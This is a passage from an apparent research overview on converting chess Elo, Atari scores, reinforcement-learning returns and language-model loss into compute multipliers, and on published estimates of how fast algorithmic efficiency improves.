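Other comparisons show the gap widening as compute grows. Stockfish 14 needed six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in short games and perhaps 16 times as much in longer ones, so the changes between them are scale-dependent improvements. *Useful data* suggests that one reason is that newer versions consider fewer continuations at each step, and the savings multiply as the search gets deeper. In a search from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined about seven times as many positions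 as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 20, but 338 times as many to reach a depth of 49. These ratios are not compute multipliers, because a program that skips more moves can miss good ones, so two programs that search to the same depth may not play equally well.

A hobbyist's match gives a lower bound for more recent engines. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a forum post, Houdini 6.03 had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, and Stockfish 18 had a hundredth of that. Stockfish still won 41 games, lost 10 and drew 49, a large enough margin that 100 games are sufficient. The multiplier between these two engines is therefore more than 100, at least when Stockfish plays at very high speed.

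### Search compute and training compute

All these chess multipliers measure search compute, while the figures for image classification measure training compute. A neural network that plays by searching uses both, and a small study of the board game Hex shows how the two trade off.

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and calculated their Elo ratings from about 700 million games. He set the rating of perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

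For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute. The curve is flat at first, when the networks play almost at random, then climbs by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute (about 150 per doubling), and flattens again at perfect play. The slope was the same on every board size. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which isn't true of every game. To check whether this assumption was distorting the curves, Jones also rated every network by its games against a single top player. The results were noisier, and the slope was about 600 Elo per tenfold increase.

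Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same logarithmic pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, and noted that it implies a power law between playing strength and compute. If each player has a strength γ such that A's expected score against B is $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$, then Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, plus a constant. If Elo rises by 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute $C$, γ grows in proportion to $C^{1.25}$. At Stockfish's 99 Elo per doubling, the exponent would be about 0.8. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such a law can be used to predict how much training compute a desired rating will take.

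These slopes come from running one method with more compute, so they don't measure algorithmic progress. But they can be used to convert Elo gains from better methods into compute multipliers. If a better training method gained 400 Elo in Hex at the same training compute, that would be equivalent to using about 6.3 times as much compute with the old method. The conversion works only on the sloping part of the curve. Near perfect play, extra compute adds almost no Elo, so even a tiny gain would convert into a huge multiplier.

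Jones then varied the number of positions that the trained networks searched during play, from one to 512. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could make up for cutting search compute by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

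In Hex, the same 400-point gain would therefore take about 6.3 times as much training compute or 8.7 times as much search compute. In chess, the difference could be much larger or smaller. Jones used tiny networks and shallow searches on small boards, so we can't use his exchange rate to convert Stockfish's multipliers into training compute.

Stockfish's multipliers also leave out the compute used to train its neural network and Leela Chess Zero, which scores the network's training positions. Some of the recent reductions in search compute came from using more compute for training, which a match under time odds doesn't measure.

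## How Atari scores and language-model loss relate to compute

Researchers can convert a higher Atari score or a lower language-model loss into a compute multiplier, as they do with Elo, by working out how much more compute the older method would need to get the same result. The conversion is easier for loss because loss falls smoothly as compute grows, while game scores often rise unevenly and sometimes stop rising.

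### The human-normalised score

Each Atari game has its own points scale, so researchers rescale the scores before averaging them. *EVaDE* (2025), a paper on a method that learns a model of the game, writes out the usual formula:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

If random play earns 200 points and the human reference is 1,200, an agent with 700 points scores 50%. The reference players were professional game testers with about two hours of practice per game, so scores far above 100% are possible. Dorner cites a median of 4,400% for human world records.

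Which agent scores higher can depend on whether researchers use the mean or the median across games. This can happen only with three or more games, because the mean and median of two numbers are the same.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 60% | 1,100% | 400% | 60% |
| Agent B | 90% | 100% | 140% | 110% | 100% |

Agent A has by far the higher mean but the lower median. Real results can be just as lopsided. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) cites two agents that scored above 5,000% on the game James Bond. On a 55-game benchmark, a score that high on one game adds more than 90 percentage points to an agent's mean.

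The median has the opposite weakness, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports interquartile means of 96% for a new agent and 84% for its baseline on the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps of experience in each of 26 games.

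Scores are also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times each on Atari 100K and found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, while most earlier papers had used three or five. This noise adds error to any compute multiplier, especially where an agent is improving slowly, because a small error in the score then becomes a large error in the number of frames.

### Why twice the score is not twice the ability

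Normalising a score shifts and rescales it, but a point can still be harder to earn at one level of play than at another. In the shooter StarPilot, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, note that averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

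In CoinRun, a game where the agent gets ten points for collecting a coin and nothing otherwise, the last points take the most compute to gain. In the same experiments, halving the ratio of failures to successes took roughly four to six times as much compute. An agent that averages 9 points would therefore need roughly four to six times as much compute to average about 9.5.

### Converting a score through a learning curve

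A learning curve shows an agent's score against the number of frames it has trained on. To convert a newer agent's score into a compute multiplier, a researcher finds the point where the older agent's curve first reaches that score. Suppose the newer agent reaches 150% after 20 million frames and the older one after 160 million, so the newer agent needs an eighth of the frames. If it also uses four times as many operations per frame, it needs half the compute, which is a multiplier of 2.

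An algorithm that learns from fewer frames can still need more compute to train. Dorner describes how researchers retuned an agent called Rainbow to learn from less experience, which cut the frames it needed more than tenfold. One version used 32 times as much compute per frame. If that version needed exactly a tenth of the frames, its total training compute roughly tripled.

The result also depends on how the threshold combines the games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) set the threshold at beating the human reference on all 57 games. An earlier agent, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames to do that, and the new agent needed 390 million, a factor of 200. The average reduction per game was a factor of 63. The factor of 200 is based only on each agent's slowest game, and the slowest were games like Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find.

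Published training curves are another source of error. Dorner found that they rarely reached the top score reported in the same paper. The shortfall was second largest for DQN, the earliest agent in the comparison, so later progress may look faster than it was.

### When the older agent levels off

Sometimes the older agent never reaches the newer agent's score. Dorner thought it unclear from DQN's learning curve whether billions of extra frames would have improved it at all. If an older agent levels off at 80%, more training will never bring it to a newer agent's 150%, so no finite efficiency multiplier exists. If its training ended before it could reach the score, the data still give a lower bound on the multiplier. For example, if the newer agent took 20 million frames and the older one still had not reached the same score after 200 million, the newer agent is at least ten times as efficient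 in frames.

Whether a multiplier exists can also depend on the threshold. DeepMind's MuZero reached a median score of 731% within 200 million frames, far above DQN. But *Human-level Atari 200x faster* lists it as beating the human reference on only 51 of the 57 games, even with longer training. MuZero therefore has a multiplier over DQN if the threshold is DQN's median score, but not if it is human level on every game.

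Scores may also level off because of the network's size rather than the training method, since a larger network trained the same way might keep improving. A fairer comparison uses the best network size for each compute budget, as researchers usually do when they plot curves for language models.

### Loss as a power law

For language models, the best loss achievable with training compute *C* follows

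$$L(C) = F + A\,C^{-k}$$

where *F* is the irreducible floor and *A* and *k* are constants fitted to experiments. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't know which of several reasonable words comes next. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the floor at 1.9 nats per token for their web text, and list other estimates from 1.68 to 2.01. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 15%, averaged geometrically.

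Because *k* is small, slight reductions in loss require large increases in compute, and the increases get larger near the floor. Gundlach and colleagues estimate *k* at 0.093 for a modern transformer, the standard design for language models. With that value, lowering the loss from 3.9 to 3.7 takes about three times as much compute. Lowering it from 2.4 to 2.2 would take about 240 times as much, if the curve held that far beyond their small experiments.

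To compare two methods, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, solve each curve for compute and take the ratio at the same loss. For a single curve, the compute needed to reach a loss *L* is

$$C(L) = \left(\frac{A}{L - F}\right)^{1/k}$$

so the compute multiplier of a new method over an old one is

$$M(L) = \frac{\left(\dfrac{A_{\text{old}}}{L - F_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/k_{\text{old}}}}{\left(\dfrac{A_{\text{new}}}{L - F_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/k_{\text{new}}}}$$

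If both methods have the same floor and exponent, the terms containing *L* cancel and leave

$$M = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/k}$$

The multiplier is the same at every loss. With *k* at 0.093, a method whose *A* is 10% smaller has a multiplier of 3.1.

No other case gives a constant. Differentiating the logarithm of *M(L)* shows that it stays level only if

$$k_{\text{old}}(L - F_{\text{old}}) = k_{\text{new}}(L - F_{\text{new}})$$

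at every loss, which requires equal exponents and equal floors. If only the exponents differ, the multiplier changes in proportion to

$$(L - F)^{1/k_{\text{new}} - 1/k_{\text{old}}}$$

and a new method with the larger exponent gains more as the loss falls. The model-growth method of Chen and colleagues, for example, had a multiplier of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at twelve times that compute. If only the floors differ, the multiplier grows without limit as the loss approaches the higher floor. Below that floor the method with the higher one can't follow, just like an Atari agent that has levelled off.

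An almost constant multiplier does occur in practice. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) compared a new language-model design with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The fitted exponents agreed to three digits, and the multiplier stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 at the four sizes trained. The fit gave the new design a lower floor, which would eventually make its advantage grow. But the floor is supposed to depend only on the text, so the difference may just be fitting error.

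Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for language models assumes a constant multiplier. Their main equation sets the floor to zero and uses the same exponents for every design and year, so a year of progress gives the same multiplier at any scale. They left out the floor because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and they report that including it hardly changed the doubling time. The shared exponents are a bigger assumption. Versions with different or changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well, so the data were not enough to determine whether the multiplier was constant.

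### Using compute as the scale for reward

Reinforcement learning has no general equivalent of the loss curve. Hilton, Tang and Schulman therefore measured an agent's performance in units of compute. They trained a family of networks of different sizes with one method. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any network in the family needs to reach the same return, which is the total reward in an episode. If one agent has twice the intrinsic performance of another, the family needs twice as much compute to match its return.

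The family then serves as a baseline for other methods. If a new method reaches some return with 10¹⁵ FLOP and the family needs at least 4 × 10¹⁵, the compute multiplier is 4, whether the return went from 10 to 11 or from 10 to 20.

Intrinsic performance *I* turned out to follow a regular pattern when Hilton and colleagues changed the size of the network and the length of training:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{E}{E_c}\right)^{-\alpha_E} + \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

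Here *N* is the number of network parameters, *E* is the number of interactions the agent has with its environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Language-model loss follows an equation of the same form, with training data in place of interactions.

They tested the equation in three kinds of environment:

- **Procgen:** CoinRun, StarPilot and the fruit-collecting game FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode, with 200 million interactions per run. When they varied the width of the networks, $\alpha_N$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 and $\alpha_E$ from 0.35 to 0.60.
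- **Dota 2:** a one-against-one version of the game, with 14 to 83 billion interactions.
- **MNIST:** a toy task in which the agent earns a reward for each handwritten digit it labels correctly. Here $\alpha_N$ was between 0.25 and 0.36 and $\alpha_E$ between 0.68 and 1.05.

The two exponents determine how to divide additional compute between a bigger network and more experience. The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.40 to 0.65 in Procgen, 0.66 to 0.80 in MNIST and about 0.76 in Dota. For language models, a careful measurement by other researchers gave about 0.50, and earlier work with a method closer to Hilton's gave 0.73. Intrinsic performance is proportional to compute by definition, so the exponents describe only the best way to divide compute, and the overlap between these ranges is not evidence that rewards and loss improve at the same rate.

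Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the precise values. They used a single learning-rate schedule for all compute budgets, had to discard the start of training to get a good fit, and ran Dota only once per network size. Their compute-based measure of performance also extends only to the highest return that the family of networks has reached, so it can't predict what return ten times as much compute would bring.

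*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a follow-up by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), found that Elo ratings do extrapolate in StarPilot and the dungeon game Craftax. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately, the one with the higher return wins each level, and the ratings are calculated from the win rates. Elo rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. A line fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP was within 45 points at 10¹⁸ and about 80 points too high at 10¹⁹, an error equivalent to a little over a factor of two in compute. Mean return extrapolated worse in both games, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller runs.

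Craftax also shows that the choice of threshold can affect which method looks better. A larger network was ahead at 10¹⁴ FLOP, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents at the middle budget were giving up fighting in order to learn to enter the dungeon. Swapping one skill for another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from training on more gameplay for the same compute.

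### Which comparisons are valid

The slopes of these curves can't be compared directly, so the table converts them into the effect of quadrupling training compute without changing the method. Jones measured the slope in Hex, Zheng and colleagues in StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues in Dota and CoinRun, and Gundlach and colleagues in language modelling.

| Task | Metric | Effect of four times the compute |
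|---|---|---|
| Hex | Elo | about 300 points higher |
| StarPilot | Elo from shared levels | about 145 points higher |
| Dota 2, one against one | TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo | about 3.2 points higher |
| CoinRun | ratio of failures to successes | 43% to 49% lower |
| Language modelling | loss above the floor | about 12% lower |

Elo gains can't be compared directly across games, because Elo depends on how often the better player wins, and chance and level design affect that differently in each game. If Elo rises twice as much for Hex players as for StarPilot agents, that doesn't mean the Hex players learn twice as fast. Likewise, a 10% gain in Atari score can't be compared with a 10% reduction in loss. A new method that matches any of these improvements without the extra compute has a multiplier of 4, which means the same thing in every row.

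Elo, game score and loss can all be used to compare algorithmic progress if each is first converted into the same resource, at a stated threshold that both methods have reached. It also helps to try more than one threshold, because a tiny improvement near perfect play, a score plateau or the loss floor converts into an enormous multiplier. A hard threshold in one field and an easy one in the other could therefore make similar progress look very different.

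## Measured rates in image classification and language modelling

Statistical fits show algorithms improving at almost the same pace in the two most-studied branches of supervised learning. In image classification, the compute needed for a given accuracy has halved about every nine months since 2012. In language modelling, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates of the halving time for language models, most of them based on benchmark scores or prices, range from two to nine months. All these estimates have wide error margins, and the newer ones often measure different things.

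### Image classification

For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu built on an existing collection of 124 classifiers tested on ImageNet, and kept at most three from any one paper. They modelled accuracy $P$ as the product of two factors:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the effective-compute term from their equation above, and $D$ is a similar term for the number of training images. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a classifier with unlimited compute but few images still can't exceed $\sigma(D)$. These separate terms allowed Erdil and Besiroglu to ask whether better methods had used compute or images more efficiently.

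Better methods mostly increased effective compute, multiplying it by about 2.7 a year. They multiplied effective data by about 1.5 a year, but the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 3.8, so the true effect on data could be zero. "Data" here means distinct images, while compute rises with every repeat pass over them. A network that needs four epochs instead of 90 therefore counts as saving compute, although a reinforcement learning researcher would call the same improvement better sample efficiency.

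The resulting doubling time of nine months is a little over half of the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet's low accuracy threshold explains little of the gap, since Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate at a similar threshold is still 7.7 months. A more likely reason is that Hernandez and Brown stopped every network at AlexNet's accuracy, while the fit uses each network's published result, which is closer to what its designers had tuned it for. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) says that this approach "averages over different performance thresholds". The gap may also be statistical noise, since the nine-month estimate's interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16.

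Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for higher accuracy among methods, compute and data. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are updated. Better methods might add ten points of accuracy at the old compute budget but only five at the new one. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, deal with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

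| Comparison | Better methods | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change in data |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Better methods account for between 25% and 71% of the gain in the eleven pairs compared, with the lower shares among the later networks. The equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the share can only fall because compute and data grew faster, and the lower shares aren't evidence that methods improved more slowly.

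### Language modelling from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2024. They gathered more than 400 models from around 200 papers, ran 25 of the evaluations themselves, and ended up with 231 models with a known date, size, amount of training text and test perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely next tokens.

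They started from a standard scaling law, in which one part of the loss comes from having too few parameters $N$ and another from having too few training tokens $D$. They then let parameters and tokens become more useful over time:

$$L = A\left(2^{t/T_N} N\right)^{-\alpha} + B\left(2^{t/T_D} D\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the time from a reference year to the model's publication. The fit determines $T_N$ and $T_D$, the times in which a parameter and a token become twice as useful, along with the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Because compute is proportional to $N \times D$, the doubling time for effective compute is

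$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

If parameters became twice as useful every 24 months and tokens every 12, for instance, effective compute would double every eight.

The median estimate of $T_C$ was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year, which later papers usually round to three. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, surveyed published rates for Epoch AI and used updated data to give a new interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, or a $T_C$ of 20 months down to two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which looks like the original 95% interval.

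A doubling time near eight months adds up to a very large gain over a decade. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They are wary of the 22,000 figure because their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000.

By their estimate, the transformer, introduced in 2017, was worth a compute multiplier of about 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace. The jump was bigger than the one Stockfish made with its neural evaluation, but progress was uneven in the same way.

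Better methods account for a smaller share of progress in language than in images, as measured by Shapley values. Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the improvement in language models to better methods and the rest to larger models and datasets. Methods account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a better one from 2016, but only 7% of the improvement from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The two fields can have nearly the same doubling time and such different shares because the share also depends on how much developers spent on scaling.

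### Differences between laboratories

Both fits are vulnerable to the selection bias that Whitfill described, because they treat all laboratories as equally good at any given date. The bias can arise because laboratories decide how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. A laboratory with a clear lead could release the best model after training on a modest dataset, while a weaker rival would need a huge one. The records would then pair large datasets with mediocre losses, making the fitted $\beta$ too small. For a given yearly fall in loss, the doubling time $T_D$ is proportional to $\beta$, so the estimate would also be too short.

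By Whitfill's rough calculation, the rate is overstated about nine times. If that held for the whole estimate, 8.4 months would become more than six years. Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work. The best remedy would be an experiment that assigns compute or methods at random or, failing that, an outside event that changed a laboratory's compute but not its methods.

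A partial remedy is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

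where $y$ is the score. The term $\delta$ captures progress that all developers share, $\nu$ captures each developer's lasting advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains for the individual model. A value of $\delta$ converts into a compute multiplier of $10^{\delta/\beta_c}$.

Shared progress was a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the doubling time is 6.7 months. This is some evidence that the older estimate isn't nine times too fast, though the newer estimate covers later models and uses a different measure of performance.

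However, the estimate is fragile. The coefficients imply a factor of 7.8 by the middle period, so all of the shared progress had happened by then. With only the 122 models from major developers, the factor is 2.2 and not statistically distinguishable from no progress. With only the larger half of those 122, it is about 51.

Separate developer terms also remove only part of the bias Whitfill describes. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score, so the assumption of equal quality is badly wrong. But among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were also 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If a developer gives its less efficient designs more compute, the same bias reappears among its own models.

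### Rates from benchmarks and prices

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also do a lot of post-training, for example to teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor measure of the effects of post-training, so researchers have turned to benchmark scores and prices.

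Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated progress from benchmark scores, as did Scher in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the price of running a model. Anson Ho's survey ends with Ho's own best guess of the rate for all training, including post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models whether AI research could speed itself up, gives the newest figure by pooling four earlier estimates.

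| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | training to a given capability | 6 (2 to 50) | 4.6 (2.1 to 12) |
| Scher | training to match an earlier model's score | 16 to 60 | 3.0 to 2.0 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | running an open model at a given score | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 19) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) |
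| Tadepalli | mainly running a model on a given task | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 9.0 (4.1 to 20) |

The ranges aren't directly comparable, because some are 80% intervals and others are 90% or 95% intervals. None of the estimates uses data from after November 2025.

Scher's rate is the fastest, largely because it follows record holders. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, a doubling time of 4.6 months or less. When they included small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold, or a doubling every two months, which matches Scher's upper figure. Yet the shared rate in the same dataset was one doubling every 6.7 months. A record holder is usually an unusually efficient developer, so a line through the records combines progress over time with differences between companies. The two contributed about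 equally to the 50-fold fall.

Scher's figure is still useful for estimating how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model, because that depends on the successful attempt that used the least compute, not the average one. But it is a poor guide to how much faster the leading laboratories improve at a fixed budget. At the very top of the benchmark, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold gain, a doubling time of 2.8 months, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

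Post-training probably explains some of the remaining gap with the 2024 estimate. Anson Ho's survey lists a roughly tenfold gain in training compute from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, which is at least as large as the gain from the transformer. Those models also use far more compute to answer a question, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. In chess and Hex, too, a program can make up for less training with more search.

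Ho's guess of ten times a year is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he jokes that it might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". One example in his survey implies a slower gain of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a general knowledge test.

Forecasters haven't settled on a figure either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by growth in hardware and spending, and estimates that effective compute rises about 11-fold a year, which it rounds down to ten. Replacing the threefold gain with Ho's guess would raise the estimate to about 37-fold a year.

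### What prices measure

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the price of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, so that a model with cheap tokens but very long answers would not look cheaper than it was. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

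To exclude any price falls caused by competition, they repeated the calculation with only open-weight models. Any company can host these, which should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, which left a factor of 3.2 for the science questions and 3.3 for the mathematics.

Both numbers come only from frontier models, meaning those that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. With every open-weight model included, the factor is 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for the science questions, which would mean that efficiency on the science questions got slightly worse. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues reasonably point out that developers of models off the frontier may be aiming for speed or other abilities. Still, the threefold rate doesn't describe the typical model. The pace also varies with the threshold, as it does in image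 classification. Across all models, prices fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of scores and 31-fold a year for the highest.

Even a perfect price series would measure what it costs to run a model, whereas the training estimates measure the compute needed to train one. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network on more text, which may take more compute to train. In games, the closest counterpart to the cost of running a model is the search compute that Stockfish needs to play at a given strength.

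Tadepalli is interested in this kind of efficiency because it determines how many AI researchers could run on a given stock of chips. The pooled rate still relies on training studies, since the price data cover few models and a short period. Its four inputs include the 3.2-fold price estimate, the 8.4-month estimate from 2024, and an estimate of about 9% a year that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. This last estimate lowers the average. The pooled doubling time of nine months therefore mostly reweights old evidence. It excludes Scher's rate and Ho's guess, which would have shortened it.

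### Models tuned to benchmarks

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can train models specifically for those tests. A small model trained on thousands of questions like those in a benchmark may match an older, larger model's score without matching it on any other task. Every estimate that relies on benchmark scores would count this as algorithmic progress.

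Mathematics offers some evidence that developers target particular subjects. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5 to 11 times, and the gap between the most and least efficient models from the same developer widened from 41 to 186 times. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. That needn't be cheating, since a model that is cheaper to train in mathematics is useful to people who want mathematics. But it means the rate for one popular subject will probably overstate the rate for general ability.

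Anson Ho thinks benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. He admits he can't be more precise. The older perplexity data are less exposed to such tuning, although Ho and colleagues warn that researchers may have drifted towards more favourable ways of testing. The benchmark-based rates may be the fairer comparison for Atari, where researchers also develop their agents on the games they use to score them.

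## Measured rates in Atari and simulated robot control

After DQN appeared in 2015, the number of frames an agent needs to reach a fixed Atari score halved about every 10 to 18 months. In simulated robot control, it halved every 11 months on average for agents that receive the robot's exact position, and every 5 months for agents that see only images. Dorner calculated these rates from results published up to August 2020. They look similar to the rates for image classification and language modelling, but they measure reductions in the experience needed, not in training compute. Some of the best-known Atari results since 2020 reduced the number of frames needed by using more computation on each one.

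### Frames needed to match an earlier agent

Dorner used learning curves from published papers and trained no agents. To find the papers, Dorner searched Google Scholar for work that cites each benchmark, then followed the references. For the full set of 57 Atari games, 13 agents had usable curves. Dorner used an early agent's median human-normalised score as the threshold and read from each curve how many frames the agent needed to first reach it.

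Dorner plotted a point for every paper, including those that set no record, and fitted an exponential curve to the points. Each point was placed at the lowest frame count anyone had achieved by the paper's publication date. If five papers in a row fail to beat the record, they add five points at the same level and flatten the curve. This reduces the influence of a single lucky result and takes periods without progress into account.

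The table gives the doubling times for four thresholds. Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51 are successors of DQN, and the scores come from *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017). The third column gives Dorner's main results, which round to 11, 10, 15 and 18 months. Of the last two columns, the first uses only the records, and the second uses the level of the record on every day up to August 2020.

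| Threshold agent | Its median score | One point per paper (months) | Records only (months) | Every day (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 117% | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 151% | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 164% | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The doubling time for DQN's score is between 8 and 12 months, depending on the choice of fit. The record for C51's score changed only once in three years, so different fits give doubling times from about one month to three and a half years, which makes the 18-month figure close to a guess.

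Progress was also uneven and almost stopped in 2016. C51 came out more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN and was only marginally more efficient. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements in 2015, and that C51 then made new ones possible by predicting the distribution of returns instead of only their average. Several improvements followed quickly, including Rainbow, which combined this idea with five others. The record for sample efficiency dates from 2018, and Dorner found nothing in 2020 that beat it on all 57 games.

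The data exclude MuZero because Dorner could not obtain its learning curve. MuZero's median score after 200 million frames was far above every threshold in the table. If it also passed DQN's score faster than any agent in the data, progress was faster than the fit suggests. A high final score doesn't guarantee this, though. An agent called LASER also had a high final score, but its score rose in almost a straight line, so it reached the lower thresholds no faster than earlier agents.

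### Simulated robots

Dorner's robot tasks include making a two-legged figure walk and making a finger spin a hinged object. In the state-based version, the simulator gives the agent the body's position and movement. In the pixel-based version, the agent gets only images and has to work out position and movement from them. Dorner fitted each task separately, at two or three fixed scores.

The ten state-based doubling times range from 5 to 24 months and average 11. In all five tasks, the higher score threshold had the shorter doubling time. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the doubling time was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000. Image classification shows the same pattern, and the cause may be the same. The Atari thresholds show roughly the opposite pattern, though the higher ones have shorter records with fewer improvements.

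The twelve pixel-based doubling times average 5 months and range from 4 to 9. They are less reliable, because the benchmark dates only from 2018 and its first entry was a weak agent. Progress also can't continue at this pace for long. Dorner calculates that, on the trend for one walking task, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, around the start of 2027.

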